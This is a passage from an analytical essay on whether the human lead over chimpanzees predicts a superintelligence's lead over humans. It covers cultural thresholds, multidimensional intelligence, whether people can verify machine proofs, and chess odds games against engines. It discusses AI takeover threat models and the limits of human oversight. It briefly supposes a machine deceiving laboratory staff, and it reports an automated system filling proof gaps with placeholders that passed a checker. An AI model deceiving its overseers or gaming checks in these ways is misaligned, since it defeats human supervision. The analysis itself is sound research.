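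The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, with many people like him, became a world power. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink humanity.

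On this view, an AI would have to surpass a whole society, with its libraries, factories and institutions, to have the lead over humans that humans have over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing an AI that capable. The criticism counts against people who use the comparison to argue that a machine slightly more capable than the best human would quickly take over.

### Can the step happen again?

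Vinding makes the stronger claim that nothing can repeat the human lead over chimpanzees. On this account, humans made two leaps from nothing to something. One was symbolic language, which lets people represent complicated ideas and build on them. The other was cumulative technology. Many animals use sticks and stones, but only humans keep improving on their ancestors' inventions.

A step from zero to one can happen only once. Before Darwin, nobody had a working theory of how species arise, and now biologists have one that they can refine but not discover again. Humans once harvested no energy except through digestion, and now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A superintelligence might have better physics and more energy, but Vinding regards such gains as "merely quantitative differences" of a kind that humanity makes every year anyway. (Vinding also argues that humans could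 understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand humans, which is a separate question.)

The history seems right to me in outline, if a little neat. Chimpanzees do teach one another some things, so their culture is not quite zero. More importantly, we can't tell who would win from the fact that an advantage is "merely quantitative". On Vinding's account, nearly every advance since the first farmers counts as quantitative, because farmers already had language and improving tools. The economist Robin Hanson, whose estimates Bostrom reports, puts the doubling time of a farming economy at 909 years and that of an industrial economy at 6.3 years. Over one century at those rates, the farming economy grows by about 8% and the industrial one by a factor of 2^(100/6.3), or about 60,000. The real world economy has not kept up the industrial rate for that long, but with growth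 rates this different, the weaker side gets little protection from both sides being past "one".

Vinding's argument works better against the claim that the size of the difference between a chimpanzee's life and a human's shows how much the next step up in intelligence would bring. That difference is no measure of the next step, because a large part of it came from a change that humans have already made.

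### Does the more intelligent animal usually win?

Unlike with humans and chimpanzees, in some pairs of species the more intelligent one does not seem to control the other. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees share their forests with leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent, but they do not run the leopards' lives, and leopards sometimes eat them. Grace also notes that elephants do not rule gnats.

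The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this objection to Bostrom soon after *Superintelligence* came out. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) observes that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable growth in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but poses little danger to it beyond the risk of trampling.

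These cases count against any general rule that the more intelligent species takes control. They fit better with a threshold above which a species can accumulate knowledge, an advantage that outweighs nearly everything else. Below it, extra intelligence is one useful trait among many, like speed or good hearing. Only humans have crossed it. If this is right, the future of machines depends on whether there is another threshold further up, and we can't infer that from a single crossing. The source of the leopard example calls it "a genuinely open question" and finds no good reason for being, say, 90% confident that such a divide exists.

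MIRI's reply to Davis, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, argues that elephants and mice are the wrong models. The advantages Bostrom describes, such as much faster hardware, easy copying and minds that engineers can edit, have little in common with the differences between mammal brains. Evolution could hardly have produced these advantages, so their absence from nature is no evidence about what they would do. I think this is correct, but it also rules out chimpanzees and gorillas as guides to machines, since they are mammals too. MIRI's argument about the machines themselves is better than any comparison with animals.

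### Replies on culture

Proponents can accept nearly all of the history above and still defend the comparison, as Bostrom does. On the first page of *Superintelligence*, he credits "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" with letting humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture. On this view, better brains gave humans power through culture, so culture isn't a rival explanation. Unlike a human baby, a baby chimpanzee raised among engineers can't become one.

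This shows that the change in brains was necessary, but not that it was an increase in *general* intelligence. The experiments with toddlers suggest that the important part may have been a fairly specific talent for learning from others. If so, the human case gives no reason to expect that making a mind better at reasoning will set off another such chain of events. The mind would have to be better at something where each gain builds on earlier ones.

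The natural reply is that AI systems already have this talent. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of the text used to train a language model. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge, and at coordinating with one another. A contributor to the leopard discussion explains that the stock is essential. Someone with the code and computers to train a modern language model in 1950 might not have got much out of it, because there was no internet to train it on.

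But some of what people inherit is not written down. It is in habits, in apprenticeships, and in factories whose owners could not explain every decision behind the equipment. Grace thinks AI systems could acquire much of this too if they had the same opportunities as people, and that last condition matters. A 21st-century human draws power from society by having a job, money, legal rights and people who listen. Humans could decline to give some of these to machines. (How far a more intelligent side can make up for a shortage of resources is a subject for the section "Can greater intelligence overcome greater resources?".)

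At an event run by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik argued that large language models may be better understood as a new cultural technology, built from the knowledge that human society has accumulated, than as an emerging artificial mind. On that view, comparing a language model with a chimpanzee or a person is a category mistake, like asking whether a library is more intelligent than its readers. Her description fits systems that people consult, but it is less apt for agents that work on their own for a day or more, and the argument about superintelligence concerns such agents.

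A machine differs most from any animal in its speed and its ability to be copied. Davis grants that a computer could be much faster than a person but objects that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since the slower machine could get there eventually. MIRI replies that saving time is exactly what worried Bostrom. A group of artificial scientists thinking a million times faster than humans could do about 115 years' worth of intellectual work in an hour and about 2,700 years' worth in a day. In three months they could do 250,000 years' worth, which is longer than our species has existed. MIRI concedes that some discoveries would have to wait for slow physical equipment such as a particle accelerator.

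Much smaller ratios would be a problem too. A contributor to the leopard discussion imagines being awake for only one day each month while everyone else carries on. After a few such days, the sleeper would probably be lost, even though everyone else had lived only about thirty times as fast.

The comparison between an individual and a society changes if an AI can copy itself. When Patel argued that power comes from collaboration, a reader replied that "a single AI is already a collective", because it can copy itself and transfer memories between the copies. One human on the savannah is not very powerful, but a large group is. Grace's warning about the Manhattan Project is based on one machine facing a hundred thousand people. It is much weaker if there are a hundred thousand machines, although somebody would have to supply the computers, and the machines would have to work together at least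 as well as people do.

### Does intelligence fit on a line?

The claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks it can't. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly 2017) invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has the evidence to do it. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could match, but is unimpressive in other ways. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans on the top rung, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Gopnik also rejects the idea that intelligence is a substance people have in varying amounts. She calls it a "folk idea" that is "very prevalent among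 AI researchers" and makes no sense in cognitive science.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop the objection in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, so to get a single number, somebody has to decide how much each should count, and any choice is arbitrary. One plausible method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally plausible method might give a very different number.

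Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with surprising errors even in the areas where it is strongest. KataGo, a Go program that beats top professionals but falls for a trick novices can avoid, fits this description. They argue that a system can make bizarre mistakes and still have outstanding general ability, just as humans can be intelligent and still be fooled by optical illusions. They also argue that a high score on an IQ test isn't enough to show that a system has such ability.

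Even if intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale, it does not follow that nothing can be more intelligent than a human. Suppose we score two agents on a list of abilities, and A beats B on every one. Then A comes out ahead however we weight the abilities, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The choice of weights affects the ranking only when each agent is better at something. A superintelligence would be far ahead of humans on nearly every ability, and we can say so without a single scale.

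Kelly doubts that such a system could exist, arguing that engineers always face trade-offs and that a mind built for every purpose will lose to specialists. That may be true of a single mind with fixed resources, but the trade-off is less of an obstacle for many specialised systems working together, which is roughly how human societies get round it.

Kelly's objection would also apply to gorillas. If "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions, then so is "smarter than gorillas", yet the gorillas' future still depends on people. Russell has made the same reply. Gorillas may well be better than us at some mental tasks, but those abilities don't help them keep their forests.

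MIRI adds that Bostrom's argument does not need a single scale of intelligence, because one can consider the abilities that would matter in a conflict, such as strategy, hacking, persuasion and technological research. Bostrom remarks that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do.

That remark undermines the village-idiot picture more than MIRI acknowledges. If we could learn nothing about what a system can do from a single number, we could learn nothing from a position far along Yudkowsky's line either. We therefore can't use the line to argue that a superintelligence would be further above Einstein than Einstein is above a chimpanzee, and so would have an even greater advantage. "Further" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which abilities they are measuring and in what units.

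### How wide is the human range?

In chess there are agreed units, and Vinding uses them to check whether the village idiot and Einstein really are close together. These are the ratings Vinding gives:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Early beginner | about 300 |
| Novice | about 800 |
| Expert | 2,000 to 2,199 |
| Magnus Carlsen, the highest human rating ever | 2,882 |
| Best possible machine (estimate) | about 3,600 |

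In chess, the best human is about 2,500 rating points above an early beginner, and perfect play is only about 700 points above the best human. From Yudkowsky's drawing, one would expect the first gap to be the smaller one. The history of computer chess also suggests that the range of human ability is wide. Programs could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, after hardware had become about a million times more powerful.

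I put less weight on these figures than Vinding does. The beginner's rating in the table mostly reflects a lack of practice, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing the designs of brains. Two people with very similar brains can be 2,000 points apart because one of them has studied chess for twenty years. The figure for perfect play is also uncertain, and leading engines already have ratings above 3,600 on the lists that rank them against one another. Crossing the human range also need not take computers four decades, as it did in chess, since AlphaGo Zero did it in Go in three days.

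If we accept these numbers, a gap of 700 points means that the best human who has ever lived could expect to score about 1.5% against the best possible machine. By Vinding's measure this gap is small, but the human would still lose almost every game. A wide human range affects forecasts of when machines will pass the best people, because it gives more warning as they move through it, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens afterwards. Davis adds, also on timing, that the closeness of Einstein to the village idiot does not show that engineers will cover the distance quickly, since we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people have in common.

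### What the comparison still supports

The case of chimpanzees does show that one species can lose control of its future to another that is neither physically stronger nor hostile. People have come close to wiping out chimpanzees, mostly in the course of getting timber, farmland and meat.

The facts that critics use also support a good argument that humans are far below the limit of what is possible. Cumulative culture took off in the first species able to sustain it, and the brains of that species have changed little since, so we would expect humans to be only just good enough to sustain it. In Brundage's paraphrase of Bostrom, we are "the dumbest animals capable of building a global community". Human history gives no evidence that a mind must forget most of what it reads, or die after eighty years, to take part in a civilisation.

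However, there could be room for abilities above ours without another threshold, and a machine that was merely better than people at the things people do might end up as one more strong competitor. To argue from the human lead over gorillas to a decisive machine lead over humans, a proponent has to point to something that could do for machines what culture did for humans. Copying looks to me like the best candidate. A human society needs twenty or thirty years to raise and train one more expert, who then has to teach the next one from the beginning. Once software has learned a skill, it could be copied to make a thousand more experts within minutes, provided there were computers to run them.

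## Could a machine's thinking be beyond human understanding?

Chimpanzees lose their forests without knowing what a timber company is. People who compare humanity's future with theirs often mean that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible as well as powerful. A person can fail to understand a plan in four ways. They may never think of it, they may be unable to follow it even after a patient explanation, they may follow it but have no way to check that it works, or they may think of it, follow it and check it too late to act.

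Humans could lose control of their future to a plan that a bright teenager could follow, either because they didn't think of it or because they worked it out too slowly. A chess player who falls for a trap can usually see afterwards exactly how it worked, and someone who knows all about guns still can't dodge a bullet. The computer worm Stuxnet is a small example. It made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 and published a clear explanation of how it worked, but by then it had already done damage.

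So even if people can understand anything, it doesn't follow that they are safe. This ability matters more when a machine works for people who review its plans before it acts, because reviewers who cannot follow or check a plan have to take it on trust.

### Are human minds universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. Part of his case comes from computing. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single simple machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can. A person with a pencil, a list of rules and unlimited paper can do everything Turing's machine does, so a person could, in principle, work through by hand any program a computer can run. On this view, another mind could surpass a universal one only in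 speed or memory, and people can add to both with paper and computers.

However, a person can work through a program without understanding it. A clerk who did every multiplication in a Go program by hand would take centuries to reach its next move, and would still have no idea why the move was good. Deutsch thinks understanding comes from guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, not from calculation. But Turing's result doesn't establish whether humans can guess every explanation, so that part of his view needs separate support.

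In online debates about universality, sceptics ask whether every person, given eternal youth, a laptop and every book ever written, would eventually invent quantum physics. If only some would, then either some humans have universal minds and others don't, or universality comes in degrees and a mind could have more of it than the cleverest human. Defenders reply that slower learners only need more time and better teaching. They may be right, but their view is very hard to test because they can blame any failure on lack of time. A mind that lacked some concept might also never notice that it was missing.

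The economist Robin Hanson makes a more modest claim, that humans can understand a good deal about minds much more capable than their own. Vinding quotes his reply to the idea that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, while humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind, from neuroscience to computer science.

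The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, appeals to laws that apply to everything. Naam's example is a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and runs on its energy. Physics limits how much it could compute, and the speed of light sets a minimum delay on messages between stars. The brain's resources would be vast but finite, so Naam expects different patterns of information inside it to compete for them, in ways that game theory and evolutionary theory can partly describe.

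Chimpanzees have no such knowledge of humans, so the comparison fails here. But knowing the laws that govern an agent isn't enough to predict what it will do. Spectators who knew all the rules of chess still couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves. Physics rules out messages faster than light, but a bank can't use it to predict which flaw in its software a machine will exploit. Using game theory also requires a list of each player's options, and that list will omit any plan nobody has thought of. These sciences are more useful for working out what a machine would need, such as electricity and computers, which helps anyone trying to limit its access to them.

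### Memory, lifespan and missing concepts

People may be unable to understand in practice what they could understand in principle, because their memory and time are limited. They can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. They can write the rest down, but they still have to take it in a little at a time, and may never see how a thousand interdependent parts fit together. A career of 40 years, at 2,000 working hours a year, comes to 80,000 hours, so nobody working alone could finish an explanation that takes 100,000 hours to absorb. A team could divide it up, as engineers do with an airliner that none of them understands completely, but only if the explanation splits into parts. A machine that thought many times faster than people would not run out of time in this way.

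The philosopher Colin McGinn proposed a stricter limit in a 1989 paper, "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, and humans can grasp some things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason for humans to be an exception, and suggested that our minds are closed to the link between brains and consciousness. If so, extra time and paper would help us no more than they would help a monkey with physics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't understand the questions of physics either, whereas humans can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. This is a real difference, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer.

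Machines might already use concepts that humans cannot grasp. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this possibility from a weaker one, that machines have ideas people were unlikely to come up with but can follow once they hear them. Their argument for the stronger possibility begins by counting the distinctions a network could make. If a network can be in N different internal states, there are 2^N ways to pick out a group of those states, and each group corresponds to a possible distinction. With only 100 states there are about 10^30 groups, far more than people could describe one by one.

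The same is true of 100 pebbles, though, and nobody thinks pebbles contain ideas beyond human grasp, since almost all of the groups are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models use distinctions for which humans have no concept. They add that researchers could locate such a distinction inside a model, measure it, and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it meant. People might therefore be able to switch off something dangerous without understanding it, provided they had noticed the danger.

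### Checking can be easier than finding

People can often tell that an answer is right without being able to find it themselves. Take the number 8,051 and look for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give it. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and it takes 23 divisions to reach 83, the first one that works. But anyone who hears the answer "83 times 97" can check it with a single multiplication:

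83 × 97 = (83 × 100) − (83 × 3) = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051

The difference in work between finding a number's factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit numbers by hand takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or about two weeks of work. Finding those two numbers from their product by trial division could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods exist, but the check is equally easy whichever one the machine used, and the person checking doesn't have to know the method or be nearly as intelligent as the machine.

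This gives some hope to people who want to supervise machines more capable than themselves. If a machine has to submit its work with evidence that a simple procedure can check, a weaker reviewer can reject bad work. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recommends something like this for AI systems that do important reasoning.

But a check covers only the question someone asked. Park warns that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question. In one of Park's examples, an OpenAI model produced a proof in May 2026 that disproved a 1946 geometry conjecture. A research team used an automated system to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's library lacked the number theory the proof needed, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing.

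Plans for acting in the world are harder to check than arithmetic, because people mostly want to know that a plan will have no terrible effects. One multiplication can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, but no single test can show that a plan is harmless, since the harm could come from anywhere and take years to appear. For example, from the 1940s, doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. The plan was easy to understand, but in 1971 researchers linked the drug to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were by then mostly in their teens.

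A longer trial would have caught that effect. But if a plan could end humanity's control over the future, testing it might itself cause that loss. And in an open conflict, a machine would have no reason to let people check its plans.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess allows a direct test of whether people can learn ideas that a machine found on its own. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

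AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity inside its network that was consistently stronger or weaker along the preferred one. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they could reconstruct those patterns just as well from human games.

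Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, with no names or explanations attached, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
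| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of nine points of material for six by the usual count. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. The grandmaster missed this plan, but it can be explained in a paragraph.

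The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, even though the researchers could not say exactly what the concept's puzzles had in common. People can apparently learn an idea from examples before anyone has put it into words.

The evidence is thin, though. All four players had the lesson, so we don't know how they would have done on the second set after practice alone, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed them to look for strange moves. The 2023 version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, described AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That goes too far, because the researchers had selected concepts that another learner could pick up. Many of the rejected patterns were probably old ideas or quirks of a single position, but one might have been an idea that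 no human could learn.

Shared concepts may also help people understand a machine's thinking. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Minds that develop separately can arrive at the same concepts if they work on the same problem, which supports Hanson's side of the argument.

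### Reading the proofs of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved many famous mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, sometimes for decades. The interesting question is how well mathematicians could follow the proofs afterwards.

One of the problems was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns formulas that combine many yes-or-no inputs into a number between 0 and 1. It holds that if the number varies appreciably, at least one input must have a noticeable effect by itself, and that the size of this effect depends on how complicated the formula is, not on how many inputs it has. It implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random data. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced on 6 November, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), that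 its research system had used an Anthropic model to find a proof.

Two days later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts had gone over the proof and understood it, and that four researchers had already written an exposition. The experts may have had longer than two days, because the company had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks earlier. Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, had not yet understood the proof himself.

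The schoolbook method of multiplying two square tables of numbers, or matrices, takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the proof as 13 pages long and non-constructive, meaning that it shows fast methods exist without supplying one.

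Outside researchers supplied the methods. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave another that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) found a simpler proof that covers more number systems than the original in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) showed in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the proof's ingredients can bring the exponent below 9/4.

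So people who had not found the proof needed only weeks to follow, simplify and extend it. This was probably easier because the model had built the proof largely from familiar parts. *What the Machine Invented* traces a central step to three techniques that mathematicians already used, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains how the proof relates to earlier human work. Outsiders can even see things in a machine's proof that its publishers miss. In November, OpenAI released a further proof that 9/4 is the true exponent. Two outside mathematicians found that it also contained the answer to another old problem, which nobody at OpenAI had realised, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026).

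Other proofs have been much harder to read. In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She called the central construction in the machine's proof "some alien craziness", and found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. Bad writing is easier to fix than a reader's lack of a concept, but people who rely on one AI to explain another's work need some reason to trust the explanation.

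The most extreme case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day. They had to establish, among other things, that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and that the code didn't exploit a bug in Lean, but they didn't have to understand the argument.

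Nobody is likely to understand the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis soon. Just reading the code would take one person more than 16 years, at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to work out the ideas for themselves. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) had warned in August of a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Software can now confirm a proof without anyone understanding it. In the past, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out, people confirmed a proof by reading it, and understanding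 came as a by-product.

So far, the obstacle seems to be length rather than any idea that humans cannot grasp. Torres cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which people created and can read. Some evidence suggests that machines reason less like people as problems get harder. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each one relied on. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled human ones. The AI and human versions were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. But people may still be able to follow an unfamiliar proof.

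Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for human understanding. Its answers can come with proofs, which computers can check and which often show why something is true. People had posed these particular problems, so they already understood the questions. The proofs were public, and nobody was trying to mislead the readers. The proofs that experts have explained so far also tend to be short, such as the 13 pages on matrix multiplication. A scheme to win an election or corner a market comes with no such proof, and its author may want to disguise it.

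Mathematicians could also take their time. Shpilka's exposition appeared 25 days after OpenAI released its proof, which is very quick for mathematics, and the delay did not make the theorem less useful. Someone who took 25 days to understand an attack on a power grid would probably be too late to stop it.

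## Can greater intelligence overcome greater resources?

A new AI system would own no armies, factories or power stations, and the people who own them could turn against it. Its computers would also run on the power grid, so attacking the grid would threaten its own power supply. Anyone who says that a superintelligence would win has to explain how its greater intelligence would overcome its opponents' far greater resources.

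Chess players have long used odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing, which gives some measurements of the trade-off between intelligence and resources. There are also historical cases in which a few hundred men brought down an empire.

### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI to an amateur's chess game against a grandmaster. On this view, there is no point in going into detail because the amateur will lose. The blogger titotal replies in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster.

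To test this, titotal played the chess engine Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. Stockfish is rated about 3,550 and titotal about 1,100, so by the Elo formula titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million games if both sides had all their pieces. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish lost about half the games. When it started without a rook, titotal lost some 20 games before drawing one and took about 30 more to win one, a success rate of about 2%.

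The winning method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one, so a full side without its king is worth 39. Stockfish without a queen has 30, so the human starts 30% ahead. If the players then exchange all their bishops and knights, each loses 12 points, which leaves the human ahead by 27 to 18, or 50%. Having fewer pieces on the board also gives the engine fewer ways to set a trap.

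An extra rook is worth only one point less than two extra bishops, but it helped the human far less. A rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late. Until then the human is in effect playing Stockfish on level terms, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference before the rook came out. Extra resources don't help if they can't be used until the outcome has been decided.

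titotal concludes that for any level of intelligence there is some shortage of resources that makes a task too hard. It would follow that humans working with a less intelligent AI that they can control might defeat a much more intelligent one that they can't. titotal admits that the experiment says very little about how large the human advantage would have to be in a real war.

It is hard to deny that there is a limit to the handicap a very strong chess player can overcome, since even a perfect player can't win with only a king. But Stockfish turned out to be a poor guide to where that limit is.

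### Engines that learn to play from behind

Stockfish ranks its moves by how they turn out against the best replies. This works well in an even game, but when the engine is far behind, every move loses against the best replies, and the ranking stops being useful.

Suppose an engine is a queen down and has two moves to choose from. If it plays the first, a quiet move, its human opponent wins 95 games in 100. The second sets a trap, where one reply wins quickly for the human but three players in ten miss it and lose. Stockfish's method favours the quiet move because it loses more slowly against perfect play. That move saves about five games in 100, while the trap would have saved 30. Something similar happens when people practise endgames against Stockfish. Its king sometimes runs away to delay checkmate by a few moves, which makes the win easier because the king no longer helps to defend.

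For the same reason, a machine trying to deceive a laboratory's staff would only need a plan that worked on the actual staff, who make mistakes.

Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, specially for odds games. These versions practise against networks that imitate human players, so they learn which positions people get wrong. They also avoid exchanges. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. By the same reasoning, the player who is ahead benefits from exchanges, which is the basis of titotal's method.

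The results look very different from titotal's. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, drew a match against Leela without its queen and lost matches when it lacked only a rook or a knight. Kaufman then offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row at "queen for knight" odds, where Leela starts without its queen and the human starts without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Even after Kaufman gave the humans more time, several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won by 20 to 14. The table's rook-odds games at slow time limits come from a November 2025 event, which Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

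| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Opponent's time for the game | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (under 3 minutes) | 50% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 (68%) |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 out of 16 (88%) |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Strong titled players | About 3 minutes | Over 86% |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 (41%) |
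| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 (average rating 2,714) | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 out of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem (average rating 2,166) | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 (71%) |

With two extra bishops, an 18% advantage by the usual count of piece values, the amateur titotal broke even against Stockfish. Queen-for-knight odds, where the engine starts without its queen and the human without a knight, give the human a similar advantage of 20%, but masters and grandmasters scored less than 14% against Leela at those odds. Kaufman estimates that if Leela starts without its queen and the human gives up nothing, the human must be nearly as strong as an international master to break even at blitz. An opponent's skill at playing from behind can therefore greatly change how much a handicap helps.

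Part of the difference comes from how much time the players have, though. Leela scored about as well in the slower games in Jerusalem as it did at blitz against the world's top 50, although the Jerusalem players were rated nearly 550 points lower on average. Kaufman estimates the effect of the slower time limit at about 600 rating points, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for ordinary chess.

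Extra time helps because the human starts with a winning position and only needs to avoid serious mistakes. Leela wins by making the board so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooks something, and a master with enough time can usually spot the danger. The human must still play very accurately. In Jerusalem, nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, measured against Stockfish's choices, and some players lost with 90% or more. Even one extra second a move mattered in the queen-for-knight challenge. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra seconds added over a minute to a three-minute game.

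Leela played below its full strength in the Jerusalem games, because it played up to 12 games at once on one graphics processor and moved at blitz speed while its opponents had the slow time limit. Most of its opponents at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

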